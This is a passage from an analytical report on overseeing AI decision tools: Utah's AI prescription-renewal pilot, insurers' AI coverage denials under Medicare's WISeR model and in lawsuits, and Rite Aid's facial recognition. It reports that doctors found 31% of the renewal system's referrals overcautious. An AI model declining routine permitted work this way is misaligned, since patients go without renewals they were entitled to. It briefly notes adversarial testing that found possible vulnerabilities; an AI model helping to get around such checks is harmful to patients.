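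Patient outcomes would be better evidence. The state could compare side effects, hospital visits and missed doses among Doctronic's patients with those of similar patients who renewed their prescriptions the usual way. After about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most of the measures of benefit were due in later phases.

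An absence of reported incidents is only mildly reassuring. Someone who faints after months on an unsuitable blood pressure medicine may never connect the fainting with the renewal. Serious outcomes are also rare and can take months to appear, so doctors' agreement with the system is a reasonable early measure. As long as a doctor approves every renewal, even excellent outcomes would show only that the system and the doctors work well together, not that the system is safe on its own.

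### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without that judgement could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

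The state's licensing division (DOPL) and AI policy office (OAIP) replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one. Medical professionals had also examined the plan before the launch, and the state had adopted many of the changes they suggested. The agencies said they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and invited the board to study the data with them.

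The reply is a good argument for letting phase one continue. It does much less to justify phases two and three, when renewals will reach the pharmacy before any doctor has looked at them. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged that doctors were reviewing renewals at the time, but objected to any plan for the system to approve them without a doctor's review.

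The board's complaint about being left out seems justified, especially since the contract called for sharing the pilot's results with it. The state has since set up a working group with the board. In the meantime, the power to cancel the pilot for missing its benchmarks is vague because the contract doesn't set any numerical benchmarks.

### What a sample of cases can find

Whether doctors review all 1,000 patients' renewals in phase two or only 10% of them makes a large difference to what they can find. Suppose that a system makes a serious error in 0.5% of cases, or one in 200, and that the errors are independent. The chance of finding at least one among *n* reviewed cases is then

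1 − 0.995ⁿ

if the reviewers recognise every error they see. The last column of the table assumes that they recognise only one in three, about the rate at which doctors caught the faulty drafts in the message experiment by Biro and colleagues.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Chance of finding an error | If reviewers recognise one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first 250 cases | 250 | 71% | 34% |
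| 10% of the next 1,000 | 100 | 39% | 15% |
| All of the next 1,000 | 1,000 | Over 99% | 81% |

At an error rate of 0.5%, 1,000 cases would include about five serious errors. Doctors who sampled 10% of the cases would most likely find none of them, and the organisation might conclude that the system was ready for even less review. Full review in phase one isn't conclusive either, because a system with this error rate has a 29% chance of making no serious errors in 250 cases. By the rule of three, it takes about 600 error-free cases to rule out a rate of 0.5% or higher with 95% confidence.

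The number of cases reviewed matters much more than the percentage. A 5% sample of 100,000 cases is 5,000 cases, which is plenty for most purposes, but a 5% sample of 2,000 is only 100. If Doctronic's system renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month in phase three and made serious errors in 0.5% of them, about 30 patients would be affected in three months. Doctors who reviewed 5% of the renewals over that period would have about a one in five chance of seeing none of those errors. An organisation should therefore set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

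The organisation can also sample dangerous cases more heavily. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners, which can cause severe bleeding. A random 10% sample would include about five of them. Reviewing all 50 would take only 45 more reviews, and doctors could still sample the allergy tablets lightly. The organisation has to weight the results when it estimates the overall error rate, because blood thinners make up a larger share of the sample than of all renewals.

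Random samples are a weak defence against people who set out to fool the system. Outside testers who deliberately attacked Doctronic's system found possible vulnerabilities. The state judged that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to ordinary users, and the system has a hard block on controlled substances, the drugs people have most reason to trick it into supplying. But if somebody found a way around the checks and shared it online, a month of clean samples from before that day would not help reviewers estimate the risk.

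### Drift and new versions

A tool that passed every stage can still become less reliable. Drift is a change over time in the cases, the data or the tool that alters the tool's reliability. For example, a service that began with healthy volunteers may become popular with people who have several illnesses, or a pharmacy network may change how it records doses. Even if the cases and the software stay the same, new medical guidelines can make a once-correct recommendation wrong.

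Some warning signs, such as a change in how often a system recommends approval, can be spotted without expert grading. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. If it handled 500 requests a month, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than about four percentage points. A jump to 80% would be a good reason to look for a cause, though the cause might be easier requests rather than a worse system. The share can stay at 72% while the system approves the wrong patients, so someone still has to grade a sample of cases.

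The vendor's deliberate changes are easier to spot, at least if the contract requires the vendor to announce them. Doctronic's contract provides for regular updates to the system's safety settings and for the use of clinical outcomes in its training. It doesn't require a changed system to go back to phase one.

One such change may already be coming. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines, because doctors considered 31% of its referrals overcautious. The state seems to be in less of a hurry. TechTarget reports that the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

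Tuning would affect the cases for which phase one provides the least evidence. For every 1,000 requests, doctors found 87 referrals overcautious and 193 appropriate. Suppose that a looser setting approves 80 of the 87, but also 10 of the 193. Ninety more patients get a quick renewal, including ten whom a doctor thought somebody should check first. Doctors reviewed no approvals like these in phase one, because the old version never recommended renewing such cases. An agreement rate of 91%, or even 99%, for the old version is therefore not evidence that the new version is right to approve them.

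A sensible retest starts by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 stored requests and sending a doctor only the cases where the two disagree. In the example, that means 90 reviews instead of 1,000. This is only a partial test for a system that interviews patients, because the new version may ask different questions, and the old conversations can't show how patients would have answered them. The organisation should therefore also put a batch of new cases through full prior review before it lets the new version act alone.

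### Restoring review and withdrawing a tool

A rule for restoring review has to respond to a real decline in accuracy, but not to every month in which chance alone produces extra errors. Suppose the invented home insurer from earlier sections now pays or holds high-confidence claims on its tool's recommendation. The tool is wrong on 2.8% of these claims. Each month the senior adjusters regrade a random 200 of them, so they expect to find five or six errors.

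| Errors in 200 claims that restore full review | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of noticing in a month that the error rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 6% | 69% |
| 12 or more | 1% | 45% |

With a trigger of 10, the invented insurer would restore review needlessly about once every year and a half. A trigger of 12 would reduce that to about once in seven years, but a doubled error rate would go unnoticed for longer. If a false alarm means a few weeks of extra work and an unnoticed rise in errors leaves families waiting in wet houses, 10 is probably the better choice.

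Some events should restore full review regardless of the error count, such as a single disastrous error, a new version from the vendor, or a test in which the reviewers catch too few planted errors.

Restoring review also requires staff. The invented insurer's adjusters normally review 40% of claims, so full review would multiply their work by two and a half. If the insurer has let the other adjusters go, it will have too few people to carry out its written rule. It should keep enough trained staff or accept that claims will wait for review.

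Utah has already narrowed what Doctronic's system may do. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards publicly questioned several medicines on the system's list. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and setting stricter conditions for other drugs. For blood thinners, these included questions about bleeding before every renewal, up-to-date laboratory results and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine. The office's list of contract changes includes the two removals but not the stricter conditions, although it may have dealt with them elsewhere.

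Experts who read the drug list prompted these restrictions, and nothing suggests that the monthly figures did. An overall agreement rate is unlikely to reveal a problem with a drug that few patients take. The same memorandum states that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory tests, but then proposes laboratory tests for several drugs on it. An organisation should have specialists reread its list of permitted cases from time to time, even when the monthly figures look good.

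If more review can't make a tool safe enough, the organisation has to withdraw it. Utah and Doctronic can each end their agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, it has to produce a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the state finds the plan inadequate. These terms let the state respond to problems nobody foresaw. But they don't require the state to act on any result, and officials who have publicly championed a pilot may be slow to stop it.

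Withdrawing the service can also cause harm. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. If the service closed suddenly, some patients would run out of medicine before they found a doctor, so the withdrawal plan should include another way for them to renew prescriptions.

### Earned autonomy and growing scope

Supporters of staged release argue that a tool should earn more freedom as its record improves. Utah's office says that its pilots leave full supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and Doctronic's long stay in phase one suggests that the state is not simply following a timetable. There is a strong case for easing review this way. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and people who run out of medicine in the meantime may be harmed. If doctors almost never change a system's decisions, requiring them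 to approve each one uses time that sicker patients need, and their attention will probably slip.

The main worry is that a tool will be given new tasks faster than evidence accumulates to support them. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to a tool after it has been accepted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

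Utah's programme is growing. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Doctronic's system is not allowed to issue first prescriptions for any condition. The state has also approved pilots for another company's prescription refills and for pelvic floor therapy. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the state has signed agreements with two large health systems to test further tools, with outside evaluators taking part. The office's slides for the licensing board mention about 40 more proposals.

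Mello's warning doesn't quite apply to Nolla, which has to pass through review stages of its own. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Doctors then review prescriptions for several hundred more patients after they go out, and finally only a sample. The middle-stage reviews are daily according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), but weekly according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The risks are also lower than with many of Doctronic's drugs, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The state seems to have learned from the earlier dispute, too. According to HealthDay, Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

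Still, Utah moved on to first prescriptions before its renewal pilot had left phase one or produced good evidence about patients' health. Successful renewals wouldn't show that an AI system can diagnose a skin condition from photographs, so Nolla's pilot has to be judged on its own results.

The risk of scope creep is greater inside Doctronic's own pilot. The company hopes to add injectable drugs, including treatments for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. Groups of medicines now advance together, and the office's description of that rule doesn't cover what happens when a drug joins a group that has already advanced. A new diabetes injection could therefore reach patients without a doctor's prior review, based on 250 renewals of older tablets. The state could prevent this by requiring every added drug to start in phase one, with its own minimum number of reviews.

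## Insurance claims and coverage decisions

A patient may go without a treatment their doctor prescribed because an insurer refuses to pay for it. Insurers decide some cases before treatment, when a doctor asks for prior authorisation (the insurer's agreement to cover a procedure), and others afterwards, when a hospital or clinic sends a claim for payment. Either way, the insurer checks whether the policy covers the patient and whether the treatment is medically necessary, meaning roughly that the patient's condition justifies it. The insurer then approves the request, refuses it or asks for more records. A doctor who disagrees with a refusal can usually send more evidence, speak to one of the insurer's doctors or appeal.

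AI can help at nearly every step. Some software selects the relevant parts of a patient's record and compiles them into a request. Other software compares the request with the insurer's criteria, recommends a decision, or estimates how much care the patient will need. Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the vendor CureIS Healthcare, that such tools may produce thousands of recommendations a day at a large insurer. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records the reviewer's name and the time.

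According to *New Report* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, patent filings from UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe software that would write requests, approve or refuse them, appeal the refusals and judge the appeals. The filings are not evidence that anyone uses such a system.

### Why approvals and denials need different oversight

A wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. Unnecessary procedures can also harm patients, but a doctor has at least recommended the treatment. After a wrong denial, the patient goes without the treatment unless the doctor appeals and wins, as health economists point out in The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*. Insurers can therefore reasonably automate many approvals and review a sample afterwards, but a person should review each denial before it takes effect.

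Some vendors say they already work this way. Humata Health describes its technology as "built for yes" and says it automates approvals for requests that meet the criteria and leaves complex cases to people, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*. Cohere Health says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

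A tool that can only approve requests may still cause wrongful denials. Suppose a tool approves 800 of 1,000 requests and passes the other 200 to clinicians, who should approve 100. If the clinicians take the missing approval as a sign that something is wrong, they might refuse 150, and at least 50 patients would be wrongly denied treatment. An insurer can test for this by mixing some requests that the tool would have approved into the clinicians' queue and counting how many they refuse.

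### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and people with disabilities. About half of its members have private plans, called Medicare Advantage, sold by insurers such as UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict and uses it for patients in skilled nursing facilities, where many people recover after a hospital stay.

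Families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used an AI tool in place of doctors' judgement and wrongfully denied patients care. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, denies using the tool for coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and at home (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company says staff base coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

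The two sides disagree about what the reviewers did. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of medical directors and care coordinators are involved in deciding to issue notices of non-coverage. A doctor's name on such a notice wouldn't settle the dispute, because the doctor could have examined the patient's records carefully or accepted the tool's estimate.

Senate investigators found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't an error rate, because some of the additional denials may have been correct. UnitedHealth also started using naviHealth and its tool at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed.

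The court held that federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but let them sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. Those claims depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. UnitedHealth could therefore lose even if nH Predict was very accurate, or win even if it was inaccurate, depending on whether the software or medical staff actually made the decisions.

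In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's design, purpose and use, and on how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The order also covers the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators, which could show whether staff had a reason to follow the tool. But UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. A trial could therefore establish who made the decisions without showing how often the tool was right.

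In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class of patients, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The plaintiffs want compensation for premiums as well as for denied care, arguing that members paid for a review process they didn't get. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that generally stops customers from challenging prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) that the company raised it far too late.

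### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether the procedure on a claim fits the diagnosis, which may not require machine learning. A mismatch can mean that the treatment was unnecessary, but it can also mean that a clerk entered the wrong code or that the reason for the treatment is elsewhere in the patient's record.

In a federal lawsuit filed in July 2023, patients allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). They argue that California law requires an individual examination of each claim. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

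If the allegation is true, the review is worthless even if the software is right about most claims. Suppose similar software flags 10,000 claims for denial and is wrong about 3% of them. A doctor who signs all 10,000 denials without opening a file corrects none of the 300 errors.

Average review time is only a rough test of whether claims got a real review. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each of six claims and signs another 994 as a batch, the average is 3.6 seconds. An average that low would show that most claims got no real review, but not which six did or how many of the denials were wrong.

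The case has shrunk. Judge Dale Drozd ruled partly in Cigna's favour and accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients usually can't see which software handled their claims, so they may struggle to show that they have a complaint about a particular tool. A further plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

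### What successful appeals measure

People often cite successful appeals as evidence that an insurer's decisions are wrong. In a letter to the agency that runs Medicare, 31 House Democrats quoted a 2018 inspector general's report on private Medicare plans and wrote that 75% of denied requests were "overturned on appeal", according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The figure covers only denials that somebody appealed, though the wording could easily suggest that three quarters of all denials were wrong.

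In an invented example, an insurer denies 1,000 requests. Patients appeal 100 of the denials and win 75 of those appeals. The share of denials that were wrong depends mostly on the 900 that nobody appealed:

| Wrong denials among the 900 without an appeal | Wrong denials in total | Share of all 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 165 | 16.5% |
| 75% | 750 | 75% |

People probably appeal the denials they have the best chance of reversing, so the overturn rate would be lower if every denial were appealed. But seriously ill patients may be unable to appeal even when they have a strong case, so the insurer can't assume that the other 900 denials were correct.

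A successful appeal doesn't prove that the tool made a mistake. The doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal, and the original denial could have been reasonable without it. A human reviewer may also have denied a request that the tool recommended approving. The overturn rate leaves out wrong approvals, because nobody appeals those.

The insurer can get a much better estimate by having independent clinicians review a random sample of the denials that were not appealed. If they review 200 of the 900 and find 20 wrong, the plausible error rate for that group is about 6% to 15%. If the 75 denials overturned on appeal were also wrong, the plausible error rate for all denials is about 13% to 21%. To find the tool's own error rate, the clinicians also have to review its original recommendations, including the approvals.

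### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, the part the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began with 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections in the spine, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and skin substitutes.

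CMS has some reason to suspect waste. Medicare's average spending on a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

In each state, one technology company handles the requests, using AI and its own clinicians. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company must have a clinician review a request and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's coverage criteria before refusing it on those grounds. The guide has no equivalent step for approvals. The company can also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing information, and it can dismiss a request that has an invalid patient number without considering medical necessity.

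CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and can then ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. They can also treat the patient without asking first, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the doctor or hospital may not be paid.

The guide also exempts doctors and suppliers from these reviews if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approves at least 90% of them. The exemption lasts at least a year, with no more than ten requests for records per year to check on them. This saves work, but nine approvals out of ten are weak evidence of reliability, since the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

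### How WISeR pays its vendors

The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings when a refusal holds. For prior authorisation, the payment for each refusal is

payment = typical Medicare cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount reflects the share of claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors already denied as medically unnecessary before the trial. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's quality score. If a procedure typically costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 10%, a refusal earns the company $450 with the best quality score and $405 with the worst. An approval earns the company nothing. CMS pays nothing for a refusal if the company approves the request on a resubmission within 120 days, and it takes back the payment if the patient or doctor later wins an appeal.

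According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes these terms encourage companies to get the decision right the first time. This is partly right, because a company has to review every resubmission, usually without further pay, so careless denials create extra work. CMS also monitors denials and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the trial.

But the formula still rewards refusals in doubtful cases. Even if a company saw a 75% chance that a refusal would be reversed, it could expect about $112 from refusing, before the cost of any further review, and nothing from approving. The quality multiplier changes this very little. A company with the worst score could make up the lost income with about 11% more refusals that are never reversed, if their average value stayed the same. CMS would therefore have to rely mainly on its audits and its power to remove a company, and these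 work only if CMS can identify wrongful refusals that nobody contests.

### What happened in WISeR's first months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial. The records show that Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned about a month before the launch that it hadn't fully tested its software. It said it would approve every request until the software was ready. This may have cost Medicare money, but it meant that unfinished software couldn't deny anyone care. Approving every request is a good default for any insurer whose tool isn't working. It didn't prevent delays, though, and in March 2026 doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits and patients in pain.

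Delays affected other states too. EFF found that companies often missed the three-day limit and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that between January and March, CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. CMS also took corrective action against Virtix, the company for Washington. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that the action concerned Virtix's slow responses and that CMS made no finding about the accuracy of Virtix's AI.

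Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and two companies together refused over 20,000, according to EFF. In Texas, which Cohere handles, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. More than half of the requests that weren't approved at first were therefore approved later, but that share isn't the AI's error rate, because some doctors may have supplied missing records.

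Private Medicare plans denied 12% of prior authorisation requests in 2025, according to a KFF analysis that Becker's summarises in *Where prior authorization stands*. That figure covers nearly all medical services, while CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a higher refusal rate under WISeR was to be expected. The comparison can't show whether the additional refusals were right.

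The best evidence so far on WISeR's effects is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in October 2026. They compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level, and visits for the other WISeR services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). There was no significant change in services that don't require prior authorisation, as TechTarget reports in *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the programme probably caused the fall.

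It is much less clear whether the fall was good. Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed, because the six months included the worst of the backlogs. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the new requirement to ask permission, which would probably have reduced treatment even if people had handled every request.

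Visit counts also leave out some of the burden on patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road for a single injection because he needed an extra visit. He eventually got the injection, so he would count as a success in both the approval rate and the number of treatments.

In a letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), members of Congress have asked CMS for waiting times, reasons for dismissals and appeal rates in each state. These figures would help, but CMS would also need independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of refusals, including those that were not appealed. It should do this before adding urgent services. A planning document that EFF obtained mentions cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, and a wrongful refusal or a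 long delay could do far more harm for these services than for most of the current ones.

### Laws that require a clinician to make the denial

Some US states now allow only a clinician to make certain denials. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually before a health plan rejects a claim or prior authorisation request as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. According to Knight, insurers can still use software to gather data, apply rules and recommend a decision.

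The Arizona rule requires more independence from the software than WISeR's does. WISeR's clinicians must conduct a medical review and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria, but the guide doesn't specify how independent they must be. The batch denials that plaintiffs allege Cigna's doctors made would clearly break Arizona's requirement of individual review.

The word "solely" still permits heavy reliance on the tool, however. A medical director who reads the tool's summary and glances at one page of the patient's record has arguably not relied solely on the tool, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise from the director's signature.

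Neither Arizona's rule, as Knight describes it, nor the WISeR guide sets an accuracy level that the AI must reach. An insurer in Arizona could comply while using a tool that was wrong in half of the denials it recommended, provided that a medical director considered each one. CMS includes accuracy in the companies' quality scores, but it scores their decisions, which combine the work of software and clinicians.

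There is still a reasonable case for requiring a doctor's review. It prevents software from denying care by itself, and it gives an unusual patient at least a chance that a doctor will notice what the software missed. Lawmakers can also require this review immediately, while a meaningful accuracy standard would need separate tests for different treatments and patients. But TechTarget reports that critics of WISeR argue busy clinicians often defer to AI. The law should therefore also require insurers to measure how many wrong denials their reviewers catch.

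Published statistics don't yet show how well an insurer's tool works for a particular service. Most insurers in federal health programmes must now post their approval rates, denial rates and response times every year, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. But they report one set of figures for all medical services combined, excluding prescription drugs, so an insurer's averages could look ordinary even if it used a good tool for knee surgery and a bad one for nursing care.

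### The records needed to reconstruct a decision

Patients, courts and regulators can check a decision only if the insurer kept the right records at the time. Knight argues that most health plans can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a case, but far fewer can produce the exact data, rules and recommendation the reviewer had. CureIS has a commercial interest in this problem, and Knight gives no survey to support the claim. The distinction still matters because the patient's records and the insurer's rules may both have changed by the time anyone checks the decision.

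For each decision, an insurer should keep at least six things:

| Record | What to keep | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The request, medical records and policy terms as they were at the time | Whether important evidence was missing |
| Tool version | The software version, settings and coverage rules | Which other patients may have had the same error |
| Output | The recommendation, confidence and any explanation that the reviewer saw | Whether the reviewer followed the tool |
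| Reviewer | The person's name, qualifications and authority to disagree | Whether the right person decided |
| Time spent | When the reviewer opened each document and made the decision | Whether there was time for a real review |
| Reason | The criterion and the facts in the patient's record that decided the case | Whether the decision was justified |

The insurer should also record when it decides a claim without using a tool. That would make it easier to settle disputes like the one over which Cigna patients were affected by PxDx. The insurer should keep the same records for approvals, because otherwise nobody can compare the cases where reviewers agreed with the tool with those where they didn't.

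Some of these records are easy to fake or misread. A file can stay open for ten minutes without anyone reading it, and "does not meet criteria" could be written on any denial. A better entry gives the criterion and what the reviewer found, for example that the insurer requires six weeks of physiotherapy before surgery and the patient's record shows only two. The doctor can then send the missing physiotherapy notes instead of guessing why the request was denied.

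WISeR requires part of this. After reviewing a claim for treatment already given, the company must send its medical review log to the contractor that pays Medicare claims. When it refuses a prior authorisation request, it must give the doctor a detailed explanation. Neither rule specifically requires the company to record which version of the AI it used or what the AI originally recommended, so an auditor might learn why the clinician refused a request but not whether the software had recommended refusal.

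An insurer can test its records by picking 20 old denials at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct how each was decided. If that person can't tell what the reviewer saw, the insurer will have the same difficulty when a patient appeals.

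## Facial recognition, customer service and stock ordering in retail

Shops often have much less time to check an AI decision than insurers, who can usually take a day or more to review a refusal before it takes effect. A guard who gets a facial recognition alert has to decide what to do while the shopper is still in the store, and a customer who asks a chatbot about a refund expects an answer within seconds. A stock order can wait an hour or two, and a mistake mostly costs the shop its own money. A review method that suits one of these uses may be useless for another.

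### Rite Aid's untested system

Facial recognition software in a shop compares each visitor's face with a watchlist of photographs. It turns each image into a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers and reports a match when two lists are similar enough (Carragher and Hancock, 2022). As with the sepsis alerts, a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses.

The FTC (2023) filed a complaint in federal court about how Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition. According to the FTC's announcement, Rite Aid used the system in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations (Murphy, *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*), and it settled without admitting or denying them.

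The complaint alleges that Rite Aid didn't test the software's accuracy before using it. The company didn't ask its first vendor for any test results, although the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. It ran a pilot in a small number of stores but didn't measure how often the alerts were wrong, so the pilot couldn't show whether the software was accurate enough to use more widely. When it changed vendors, it again asked for no evidence. After the pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

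The way Rite Aid built its watchlist made false matches more likely. The company told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, many of them in blurry or badly lit pictures. A longer list causes more false alerts because each shopper can be mistaken for anyone on it. If the chance of a false match with any one entry is one in 100 million, a scan against 100 entries has about a one in a million chance of causing a false alert. That chance rises to about one in 3,300 with 30,000 entries.

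Many of the alerts must have been wrong. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system raised over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the store that had added the person. One entry caused over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores in five days. Another, which a Bronx store added in May 2020, caused over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match, but Rite Aid left the entry active. Catching this required no expertise in faces, because a simple rule could have suspended any entry that set off alerts on both coasts within a day.

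### What Rite Aid's staff did with the alerts

The system relied on an employee to check each match before acting on it. It sent the two photographs and an instruction to the employee's phone, and told the employee to follow the instruction only if the match looked right. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

The employees had little to help them judge whether a match was correct. The software calculated a confidence score for each match, but the alerts generally left it out, even though matches with low scores were more likely to be false. Low scores were also significantly more common in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for entries with typically feminine names. Company policy called for one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid rarely checked that anyone had received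 it, and the training never covered how to compare two faces. Staff were also supposed to call out the person's name before asking them to leave, but most entries contained no name.

Many employees went beyond the instructions in the alert. When told to observe a shopper or offer customer service, they more often recorded asking the shopper to leave than observing them. In one store, staff called the police and asked a Black woman to leave because of a match with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. People who could see that two photographs didn't match still acted on the alert, which is a clear case of automation bias.

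Rite Aid also had no way to learn from these errors. Its second system let staff record the outcome of each alert, and company policy required them to, but they skipped about two thirds of the alerts. The thousands of false matches they did record prove there was a problem, but an error rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows the outcomes of the other alerts.

### The tests the order requires

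The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. If the company uses facial recognition after that, or any other surveillance system that uses biometric data such as voices, it must test the system before launch and at least every 12 months.

The tests must closely reproduce real conditions, including what the staff do. The company must measure how often the output is wrong by checking it against other evidence, such as an identity document. It must also look for the causes of errors and for differences by race, sex, age and disability. Everyone whose data the company uses in a test must consent.

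Tests on volunteers can miss error rates that would produce many false alerts when a shop scans so many people. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent scans without a false alert rule out only error rates above about one in 1,000. A chain that scans a million faces a day could still get 1,000 false alerts daily. The order also requires a record of whether each alert was wrong and what staff did about it, which may therefore be more useful than the yearly test. Rite Aid must also review the watchlist every month and remove any picture that has caused two or more wrong alerts, a rule that would have removed the Bronx entry almost at once.

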